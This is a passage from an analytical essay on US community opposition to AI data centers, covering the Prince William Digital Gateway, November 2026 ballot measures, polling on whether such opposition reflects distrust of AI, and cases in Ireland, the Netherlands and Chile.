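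Building and pollution permits generally come last. The officials who issue them mostly check a project against written standards, so opponents have to argue that the project doesn't meet those standards. A moratorium avoids this difficulty because it applies even to projects that do. Prince William County, Virginia, approved some data centers without a vote by elected officials until September 2026, when its supervisors voted unanimously to end the practice, according to Lewis and Yurrita (2026, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

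Opponents can also try to remove officials who approved a data center. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Residents of Festus, Missouri, petitioned for recall elections against the mayor and three councilmen, but the council, which included those three, refused in 4–3 votes to call the elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). A judge dismissed the resulting lawsuit in August (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*).

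### The Prince William Digital Gateway

One of the largest data center projects that opponents have defeated, the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, took almost six years to fail. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) traces the project to late 2020, when landowners along a rural road in Gainesville told county supervisors they wanted to sell to data center developers. The plan grew to about 2,100 acres and as many as 37 buildings, next to the Civil War battlefield at Manassas. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposed the project, estimated it would need 3 to 6 gigawatts of power, roughly what 3 to 6 million households use.

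The county had good financial reasons to want the Digital Gateway. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board of supervisors, hoped to rely less on taxing people's homes, and data centers were already helping. The county expected about $65 million from them in its 2020 budget and expects about $550 million in its 2027 budget, even without the Digital Gateway.

The supervisors changed the comprehensive plan in November 2022. Residents sued over the change and lost on appeal in July 2025, according to Potomac Local News' *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input* (2025). They had more success at the polls, where Wheeler lost her party's primary in June 2023, but she and the rest of the outgoing board stayed in office until the end of the year. In December, after a 27-hour meeting, the board approved the three rezonings 4–3.

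A homeowners' association and neighboring residents sued again. Their case was mostly about how the county had advertised the hearing, rather than noise, power lines or the battlefield. A circuit court judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on March 31, 2026. The notice had broken both state law and the county's zoning ordinance, according to Potomac Local News' *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*. The law firm Williams Mullen told developers that courts can void even a very large approval if a county does not strictly follow the rules on notice, timing and access to documents.

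The county could have repaired the defect. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the circuit judge had ordered the board to redo the vote, and the appeals court left the change to the comprehensive plan in place. But by then voters had removed the supervisors who supported the project. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told Northern Virginia Magazine that the new board would not have approved it. On July 2 the developer QTS ended the project and withdrew its appeal to the state supreme court, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). Five days later the supervisors unanimously rejected another data center plan, covering nearly 2,000 acres, as WTOP News reported in *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

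Merritt rightly credits public opposition with killing the project but leaves out how much depended on the lawsuit. The voters who removed Wheeler could not stop the outgoing board from voting, and a new board cannot easily reverse a rezoning its predecessor granted. The lawsuit alone might have delayed the project only until the county held a properly advertised hearing. Opponents needed both the election and the lawsuit, and the lawsuit depended on the county having made a mistake.

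### How many projects opponents have blocked or delayed

Journalists most often quote a figure from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, the most in any quarter since the tracker began in 2023. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

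Headlines often shorten "blocked or delayed" to "blocked", as in The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* and Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). A blocked project is very different from a delayed one for a town, and for anyone estimating how much computing capacity the country will have. Data Center Watch's free summary gives only the combined figure. It doesn't explain how long a delay has to last to count, or how the researchers decide that opposition caused it rather than, say, a power shortage. The firm sells the data on individual projects separately.

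The tracker's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, listed blocked and delayed projects separately, at $18 billion and $46 billion. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion in projects that were blocked or delayed. This is only a rough guess, because the opposition has become much better organized since the first report.

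Delayed projects can still fail. The Digital Gateway was delayed in late 2025, with appeals pending, and was dead by July 2026. In October 2026, Amazon also dropped plans opposed by residents and officials for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

The Festus project is harder to classify, since it could reasonably be described as either delayed or moving at an ordinary pace. Carbery reports in *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project* that the developer, CRG, had not submitted plans or applied for permits by June 2026. A residents' group is suing the city and the developer, with a hearing due on December 10. But in September the council approved engineering work to expand the water system for the data center, Carbery reports in *City Council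 OKs engineering work tied to data center development*.

The dollar figure has other weaknesses as a measure of what opposition has stopped nationally. It adds up the announced cost of projects, and developers sometimes announce more than they will build. A company blocked in one town may build the same project in another. John Dinsdale of the market research firm Synergy Research Group told Northern Virginia Magazine that local opposition and the availability of power were moving investment from Virginia toward Texas and the Midwest. The figure can also be too low, since it leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight.

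Developers have also begun to sue local governments that reject their projects, and have won some of these cases, according to TechRadar. Some blocked projects may therefore only be delayed.

### Pauses imposed by states

A local moratorium covers only one town or county, so opponents have increasingly asked state governments to act. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's one-year pause began in July and will end in the summer of 2027 unless the state extends it.

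Texas matters more to the industry because so much construction has moved there. On September 21 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed data centers, told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him in November, campaigned for a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The legislature could pass them in a session that ends in mid-2027, according to Stanciuc. Both states will therefore probably have to decide next year what permanent rules should replace a pause.

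A halt to new permits does not by itself cancel existing ones. Sites under construction in Texas include the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is meant mostly for Anthropic. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers account for about 45% of planned U.S. capacity. That estimate depends on what new governors and legislators will do, and a restriction could range from a ban to a higher electricity price.

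If one state pauses data center construction while others keep building, the pause may mainly benefit its neighbors. The federal moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would avoid this by applying in every state, but Congress has not passed it. Local restrictions are also open to preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. A state legislature could use it to override a town's ban.

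### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

On November 3, voters in parts of 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that the side favoring restriction won 40 of them. CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Some other counts are higher, perhaps because they include questions that concern data centers less directly. Ruddock gives 13 states, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives 45 measures.

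The measures asked for very different things. The table groups them using Ballotpedia's descriptions.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full ban on data centers | 5 | Passed |
| A partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
| A six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, a public vote on large projects, or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
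| A non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Passed |
| A non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning, permission or negotiating terms for particular sites | 6 | Failed |
| Extra review of certain developments, including data centers | 1 | Failed |

Only 17 of the 41 were bans, and nine had no legal force. It is also unclear which bans were full and which were partial. Ballotpedia counts three full bans in Ohio, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five places there that approved outright bans. Some bans have narrow exceptions, which may explain the difference.

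Some measures still allow data centers that the community wants. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers must give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax incentives.

The industry's only win in the table is in the last row. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra layer of review for industrial projects, but that was not a vote to approve a data center.

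Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against data center development, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. At least five Ohio communities, including Sunbury, Pataskala and Granville, passed restrictions with more than 70% of the vote, Ruddock reports. The measures shared a ballot with the midterm elections. Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, had record turnout, according to Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. The results therefore cannot be explained by a small group of activists voting while others stayed home, which is a risk in local votes because turnout is often low.

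The places that voted are still a poor sample of the country. A town holds such a vote because somebody has proposed a data center there or nearby, or because residents have organized against one before it arrives. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so opponents cared enough to write and circulate them. Residents who are content with their town's data center have no reason to call a vote, and many states don't let residents put a question on the ballot. Half of the measures were in one state, and four were in one small Ohio city, Wilmington. Fewer than 40 places voted, in a country with more than 19,000 towns and cities.

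Better samples suggest that opposition is common elsewhere too. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, almost the same as the share in the local votes. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. These figures make it unlikely that the 41 measures came from a few unusually hostile towns. But a town that votes no may give up tax revenue, while answering a poll has no such consequence. A fair test of what the public would choose requires votes in randomly chosen places on real offers, with the benefits and drawbacks spelled out.

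Voters also favored limits in all six earlier votes of 2026, including a June vote on a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, a city of 60,000. Three more local votes are due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

Campaigners in Ohio want to go further in 2027 with an amendment to the state constitution banning data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. The ban would apply even in towns that want one. The campaigners need signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so the record turnout has raised a requirement that was already more than 400,000.

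### Ireland, the Netherlands and Chile

Disputes in other countries have followed some of the same steps, but national governments and courts have played a larger part in the outcome. In Ireland, Apple announced an €850 million data center at Athenry in 2015, and a few objectors challenged it through planning appeals and the courts. Apple gave up the project in 2018, even though it had won in the High Court and many people in the town wanted the data center. As with the Digital Gateway, delay did much to stop the project.

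Ireland's electricity regulator has since had a greater effect than any local objector. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. In 2021 the regulator told grid operators to consider whether the local grid had room for a new data center and whether the center could supply its own power. New grid connections around Dublin largely stopped. Under conditions the regulator set in December 2025, a new data center must have generators or batteries on site or nearby that can match its demand, and must eventually cover 80% of its annual use with additional renewable power from Ireland. These rules address the risk to the grid for everyone in the country, but they give neighbors no say over a particular building.

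In the Netherlands, a local dispute led to national limits. The council of Zeewolde, a farming town east of Amsterdam, approved a very large Meta data center in December 2021. Two months later the national government halted new data centers larger than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts for nine months. In March 2022 a local party that opposed the Meta project won the town's election, and Meta abandoned the project in July. The government later made the restriction permanent, except in two areas in the north that already had such centers. Outside those areas, a developer refused by one town can no longer try another, as it can in the United States, although towns still decide on smaller data centers.

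Google had a 2020 permit to build a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, but residents objected to the water it would use during a long drought. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer beneath the city. That September, Google said it would restart the application with air cooling instead of the original system. Residents got a different design, but the court gave them no right to refuse the data center.

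## Whether opposition to data centers is opposition to AI

The ballot results show that many voters reject data centers, but not why. According to the proxy reading, people oppose data centers mainly because they oppose or distrust AI and its makers. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, thinks this is true of many opponents who have no data center nearby. "What they oppose is AI," he said (Bove 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing*). The blogger Andy Masley argues instead that people are reacting to specific claims, many of which he considers false, about how data centers affect the places around them.

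The fourth premise of the argument for wider decision-making depends on which of them is right. If people mainly want to protect their electricity bills and water, a better-designed data center might satisfy them, and their opposition would be weak evidence that they want a say over AI.

### How many people oppose a local data center

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% opposed it strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants since 2001, and opposition has never exceeded 63%.

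Two months later, the communications firm Milltown Partners found far less opposition. In its poll of registered voters, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. One reason is that Gallup offered no middle answer, so only 2% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 28% of Milltown's.

A fairer comparison is therefore the share opposed among those who picked a side, which the table shows for seven polls. The others are two by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, one from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, a Harvard and MIT poll described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), and one by the polling firm Public First, published in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*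 (2026).

| Poll | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 65% | 26% | 71% |
| Milltown, May 2026 | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First, August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 64% |

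Annenberg's spring poll and Gallup's nearly agree once people who gave the middle answer are left out, so that answer explains most of the difference between the two. It explains only part of the difference between Gallup's poll and Milltown's. Milltown's use of online panels doesn't explain the rest, because Change Research also polled online. Milltown's 34% is probably an outlier. The firm advises leading AI companies, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to prefer a low figure.

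Milltown's respondents were more hostile when asked about data centers in general, with 49% supporting a moratorium on new construction and only 16% opposing it. At least 15% of the sample therefore wanted a halt to construction without opposing a data center near their own home, the reverse of NIMBY. Some of these people may not have thought it through. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found in a YouGov survey of 2,187 people that about 10% supported both a ban covering their county and a new data center in it.

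### Signs that AI is part of the reason

Researchers at the University of Virginia randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people assigned the warehouse, power plant or landfill weighed its pros and cons, while those assigned the data center were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

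The experiment is good evidence that people think about data centers differently, but weaker evidence that their views of AI cause their opposition, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign those views. Few people have strong feelings about the landfill industry, so respondents in the other groups also had less to judge. The monitor doesn't give the size of the differences, so it is hard to tell whether AI explains most of the opposition or only some of it. The institute considers data centers vital to national security and wants the country to be able to build them.

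Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online in August about ten kinds of development in their community. Data centers were the least popular, with opposition 20 points higher than support. Support exceeded opposition by 2 points for power plants and other electric infrastructure, the next least popular, and by 21 points for warehouses. Heatmap's August polling found that Americans would rather have a coal plant nearby than an AI data center, according to an opinion column in the Washington Examiner. Coal plants pollute far more, so either people are badly mistaken about what data centers do or they object to something besides pollution.

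Public First also asked whether the country should build more data centers for particular purposes, and included an office for comparison.

| Build more of this in America? | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| An office for a new American AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
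| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Support for data centers was 11 points lower when they were for AI training than when they were for banking and streaming, and opposition was 9 points higher. Respondents could reasonably assume that the buildings would look much alike and use similar resources, so this is some of the best evidence that AI itself puts people off. The effect was larger among people planning to vote for Democrats. They favored data centers for banking by 41% to 27% but opposed those for AI by 12 points, while Republican voters favored both.

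An AI laboratory's office is a useful test of opposition to AI itself because it needs little water and makes little noise. Twenty-nine percent of respondents opposed such an office somewhere in America, compared with 25% who opposed an ordinary office complex in their own community. Some people evidently dislike AI enough to oppose an office, but they are far fewer than the 46% who oppose a local data center.

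Location mattered about as much as purpose. People were almost evenly split on data centers for training AI somewhere in America, but they opposed a data center in their own community by 20 points, even though that question didn't mention AI. ITIF, which published the poll, argues strongly for building more data centers. In its release, it overstates support for data centers used for banking by calling 42% a majority.

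Another test varied the rules for AI but kept the data center the same. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls and research on advanced AI. When a local data center was described as having no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out. With AI safety rules attached, that fell to 38%, and 47% would allow it. AI safety rules don't reduce a data center's noise, so the change suggests that people were thinking about AI. But the phrase "no AI-specific rules" may itself have alarmed people who hadn't been thinking about AI, and some may have taken "guardrails" to include protection for their water and bills.

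In February, Echelon Insights asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support a nearby data center if it trained AI models. In *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, Davis treats the share who answered "more likely" as the level of support for AI data centers. On that basis, support among people aged 35 to 49 falls from 45% to 26%. But supporters who didn't care whether the data center trained AI models would have no reason to answer "more likely", so the two figures can't show how far support fell. A data center company partly funds Davis's column.

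### What the distance from a data center shows

Milltown's most widely reported finding is that only 8% of opponents know of a data center near their home. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026), Milltown also found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than proximity did. Milltown concluded that the opposition isn't mainly a matter of "not in my backyard".

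The 8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people who would object to a landfill next door don't live beside one either, but that doesn't mean they are really objecting to something larger. NIMBY objections are often to buildings that don't exist yet. Many people also probably live near a data center without knowing it, since about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, according to Pew figures that Bove cites.

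Pew found that living close to a data center makes little difference to people's views. This counts against the idea that most opponents have suffered from noise or higher bills themselves. They presumably formed their opinions from the news, social media or other people, but what they heard may have been about water shortages as easily as about AI.

Local disputes seem to affect support for data centers more than distance from one does. The *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), based on polling for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, reports that voters in rural counties with contentious data centers were less supportive of local data centers than voters overall. Suburban and urban voters with contentious projects, and voters who already had data centers, held much the same views as everyone else.

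### Signs that people object to the local effects

Opponents of data centers most often cite the use of resources. When Gallup asked them in April to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI accounted for most of the remaining answers. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that "water", "resources" and "environment" were the words opponents used most often in a June survey of 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia institute.

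Residents raise similar subjects at public meetings. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) used a language model to classify about 10,000 passages from 1,707 local government meetings. Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities each came up in roughly 25% to 40% of the meetings about data centers, while noise and traffic came up in 10% to 15%. Meetings where mostly residents spoke were much more negative than those where only officials did. The researchers had no category for AI, so they didn't measure how often people mentioned it. Residents also have good reason not to mention AI when a council can act only on local effects.

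For the Harvard survey, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 how a large data center would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and the quality of life in their area. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard professor who designed the survey, then compared how closely each belief was connected with support, instead of relying on the reasons people gave. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them, but about half of that difference disappeared once Ansolabehere accounted for the other beliefs.

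On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored .51. Warehouses scored .61, car factories .57 and petrochemical plants .37. Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects.

This is weaker evidence against the proxy reading than it seems. Views of AI weren't among the factors he compared, so the results can't show that quality of life matters more than AI. "Quality of life" is also very close to an overall judgment of the data center. Someone who dislikes AI might well say that an AI data center would make the town a worse place to live, and the analysis would count this as a concern about the town. The survey is also out of date. In November 2025 data centers were only slightly less popular than warehouses, but by August 2026 they were 41 points behind in Public First's measure of net support.

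Change Research tested the role of AI more directly. In April 2026 it told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store information and process data. Nationally, 55% of the first group opposed data centers, compared with 51% of the second. For a data center in the voter's own area, the wording made almost no difference.

This result can be reconciled with the Public First poll, in which purpose mattered a good deal, because leaving AI out of a question is different from telling people that a data center is for something else. By April most voters had probably heard that companies were building data centers for AI, so they may have assumed that purpose in both versions of the question. Public First told people that the data center was for banking or streaming, and some of them may like data centers better when they have a use other than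 AI.

A data center's source of electricity seems to affect support even more than its purpose. In a survey reported in Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck Feb 18* (2026), respondents opposed data centers powered by fossil fuels by 16 points but supported those powered by clean energy by 25 points. This 41-point swing is about twice the difference between banking and AI in the Public First poll. If people opposed data centers simply as a way to oppose AI, the power source shouldn't make much difference to them. However, a clean energy group found that clean energy increases support, and an AI policy group found that AI safety rules do, so people may respond well to almost any reassuring condition in a survey question.

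### Why opposition rose in 2026

In 2026, Annenberg found that the share of people opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Views of AI's effect on the country and demand for more regulation hardly changed over the same period, so a growing dislike of AI can't explain the rise.

Beliefs about local harm did change. In polling for POLITICO, Public First found that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, according to BTW Media. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that Public First also found that many more people had come to believe data centers raise electricity bills, deplete the water supply and harm the planet. This is what one would expect if Masley is right that people turned against data centers because of what they heard about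 them.

The opposition could also have come before the beliefs, since people who have turned against a project are quicker to believe bad things about it. Or people who already disliked AI may have come to see data centers as a way to oppose it, in which case opposition to data centers would have risen while views of AI stayed the same. To test this, pollsters would need to ask the same people about both subjects several times and see whether the link between their answers grew stronger.

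### Opposition among people who use AI

If people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI, those who were more positive about AI should be much less opposed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of nonusers were pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, but 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centers.

These figures imply a weak link between pessimism about AI and opposition to data centers. Suppose that pessimists about AI oppose data centers at one rate and everyone else at another, and that neither rate depends on how much people use AI. Between nonusers and heavy users, the share of pessimists falls by 25 points and opposition falls by 4, so the two rates must differ by 4/25, or 16 percentage points. About 71% of pessimists and about 55% of everyone else would then oppose a local data center. On these assumptions, more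 than half of Americans would oppose one even if nobody was pessimistic about AI.

This is only a rough estimate, because the groups are small enough that the real difference in opposition could be anywhere from zero to 10 points. At 10 points, the two rates would differ by 40 points, which is a strong link. Age could also hide part of the link, since young adults use AI a lot but 70% of those under 30 oppose a local data center, the highest share of any age group. However, Annenberg found that AI use in its earlier survey didn't predict later opposition to data centers.

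Annenberg's survey is also a limited test of the proxy reading because Annenberg asked how AI would affect the country, not whether people trust the companies that make it. A programmer may use a chatbot every day, expect AI to do a lot of good, and still resent the company that wants to build a data center next to her house.

### Stated reasons and distrust

People often don't know why they hold an opinion, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Supporters of the proxy reading argue that opponents of data centers start with a general dislike of AI and large technology companies, then adopt whatever complaint is available, such as one about water. This would explain why complaints about water continue even where the facts don't support them.

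Some evidence suggests that resource use doesn't fully explain the opposition. In Gallup's March survey, 78% of people who worry about the environment opposed a local data center, but so did 52% of those who don't. Third Way, a center-left think tank, asked about data centers that would use no water and add nothing to other customers' electricity costs. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that even then, 43% supported building them in their state and 41% were opposed. Many of these opponents must have other objections, but those could be to noise, the loss of farmland or new construction in general rather than to AI.

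People are more likely to say that AI matters when a pollster suggests it. In June, the University of Virginia institute asked people how much five factors, including the development of AI, had influenced their judgment. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five had. Most people therefore say AI has some influence on their views, although few opponents mention it first. But people can easily agree that every item on a list matters, so this result can't show how much AI influenced them.

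Distrust of companies may be the most likely deeper cause of opposition. Sagatelova and Becker conclude from an online discussion with 100 swing voters that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. Third Way, which wants the country to build more data centers, cautions that the group is too small to represent the whole population. Participants expected data centers to benefit others but not them. Milltown's figures are similar, with 59% citing gains that would go mainly to companies, behind only rising energy bills (67%) and ahead of water use (57%) and noise (36%).

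One part of the Third Way discussion fits poorly with its conclusion, because it shows participants worrying about AI as much as about corporations. They watched the investor Kevin O'Leary defend a data center in Utah by pointing to the jobs it would create, while the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs could justify what AI might do to other American workers. Participants overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, including many liberals who rarely agreed with him.

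The distinction matters because the proxy reading includes distrust of AI's makers. A resident who thinks AI is useful but doesn't believe its makers will keep their promises is judging the people who control AI, and that judgment is arguably more relevant to the case for wider decision-making than a dislike of chatbots. But distrust of government partly weakens that case, because elected officials would run many of the procedures that might replace private control.

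The evidence supports a weaker version of the proxy reading. AI and distrust of its makers probably add a good deal to the opposition, as the Public First poll suggests, but a large part would remain if data centers served only banks and video streaming. Nobody has shown that AI is the main reason, and the Annenberg results make that unlikely. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. A vote against a data center shouldn't count as a vote against AI, and direct survey questions about AI are better evidence of what people think of it.

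### Whether information changes people's minds

If mistaken beliefs about water cause the opposition, accurate information should reduce it. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, appeared to find a very large effect when it told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Its *Data Centers* (2026) describes the result as a 31-point net shift in support, and concludes that the opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts".

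After reading the statement, 37% of voters said it made them more supportive of data centers and 6% said less supportive. The 31-point figure is the difference between these shares, not a rise in support. Many of the 37% may have supported data centers already, or may still oppose them but feel slightly better about them. Masley cited the figure as a swing in support, but agreed to correct it after a reader pointed out the mistake.

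The other arguments the Rainey Center tested did about as well, with net scores from 24 to 37 points. They included the claim that AI keeps prices low and a warning that family photos could end up in Chinese data centers. When such different arguments all seem to work, some respondents are probably just being agreeable. The highest-scoring statement was that new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid, which is true of some but far from all of them.

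Milltown's tests had more modest results. Its best message was that data centers can save families money through local taxes and investment in energy. That message raised support by 11.4 points, according to StrategyCorp's *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), which advises Canadian developers on how to win approval. The gain is useful to a developer, but Change Research found that support for local data centers had fallen by about 25 points in a little over a year.

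Voters found commitments about water more convincing than comparisons. A statement that a data center cools itself with reclaimed wastewater convinced 64% of voters, and one about recycling the same water convinced 61%. The statement that data centers use 0.2% of the country's fresh water convinced only 43%, and a comparison between an hour of PlayStation and 200 AI prompts convinced 27%. StrategyCorp thinks voters hear comparisons as an attempt to dodge the question.

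These results don't settle whether water is people's real objection. Even good information leaves most opponents unmoved, which is consistent with the proxy reading. But people may ignore information about water because they don't trust the company that provides it, and a promise they could enforce might persuade more of them. Milltown also found that AI can be part of the case for data centers. When it tested arguments about the benefits of AI, 46% of voters chose earlier detection of cancer and better treatment as the most convincing, while 11% chose economic growth.

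### What people would accept as payment

Money clearly affects how people answer polls about data centers. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* reports a poll in which support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills, and opposition reached almost 60% at $50. This shows that supporters care about their bills, but it shows less about people who were opposed from the start.

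The University of Virginia institute asked people who opposed a local data center or had no opinion how large a hypothetical one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be for them to support the project. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000. Another 22% would accept only payments above $1 million.

The National Security Institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is less than 2% of the cost of a $15 billion project like the one proposed in Pennsylvania, but in a county of 500,000 people the payments would cost $5 billion. Since $10,000 is the median, about half of the people who didn't already support the project would still want more.

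A person who fears AI might still reasonably take money to accept a data center, because blocking one wouldn't stop companies from developing AI. The 22% who held out for more than $1 million may include people with a principled objection to AI, but also people who love their farm or who wanted to reject the question. All of the answers were about hypothetical money.

A payment also doesn't settle who makes the decision. In the Rainey Center poll, 66% of voters supported requiring developers to sign a community benefit agreement before construction begins. Asked who should have the primary say over whether a data center gets built, 48% chose the community itself, through a public vote, and 9% chose the federal government. These answers are evidence that many people want a direct say over data centers, whatever their reasons for opposing them, but the poll had no question about who should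 make decisions about AI.

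## How far public opinion reaches national policy and the companies

People sometimes get a direct say over a data center, but there are no referendums on AI models. The public can try to influence AI policy less directly, by answering officials' requests for comment, electing presidents and legislators, or leaving a company as customers. When a policy matches public opinion, that doesn't prove the public influenced it, because the government or company may have had its own reasons for adopting it.

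### Public consultations

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three governments that asked the public about AI and published the comments. The United States asked whether developers should release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the model. Colombia asked about a roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI, and Australia asked how to support responsible AI.

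| Country | Comment period | Comments | Comments per million residents | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About five weeks, early 2024 | 326 | About 1 | Individuals (74%) |
| Colombia | Just over a week, early 2024 | 73 | About 1 | Academics (58%) |
| Australia | About nine weeks, mid-2023 | 510 | About 19 | Individuals (36% of published comments) |

The governments did little to attract ordinary people. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration announced its request for comment in the Federal Register and in speeches at Washington think tanks, then asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the announcement. Australia tried harder, with roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Public interest there may also have been higher because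 the consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry said the comments had improved the document, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content. The American agency acknowledged the comments without explaining how they had affected its report. Australia published a response that matched public concerns with planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group of the kind some commenters had asked for. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That judgment seems harsh on Australia, although the expert group lasted only until September 2024.

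A government that did what these commenters wanted would not be following public opinion either, because people who answer such requests tend to be insiders or to have strong views. In the American case, anonymous commenters strongly favored openly available models. The agency recommended against restricting these models for the time being, but nobody can tell whether the comments affected its recommendation.

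Participation can be high, as it was in early 2025, when the Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments on its planned AI strategy. But people need some reason to think officials will listen, and across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

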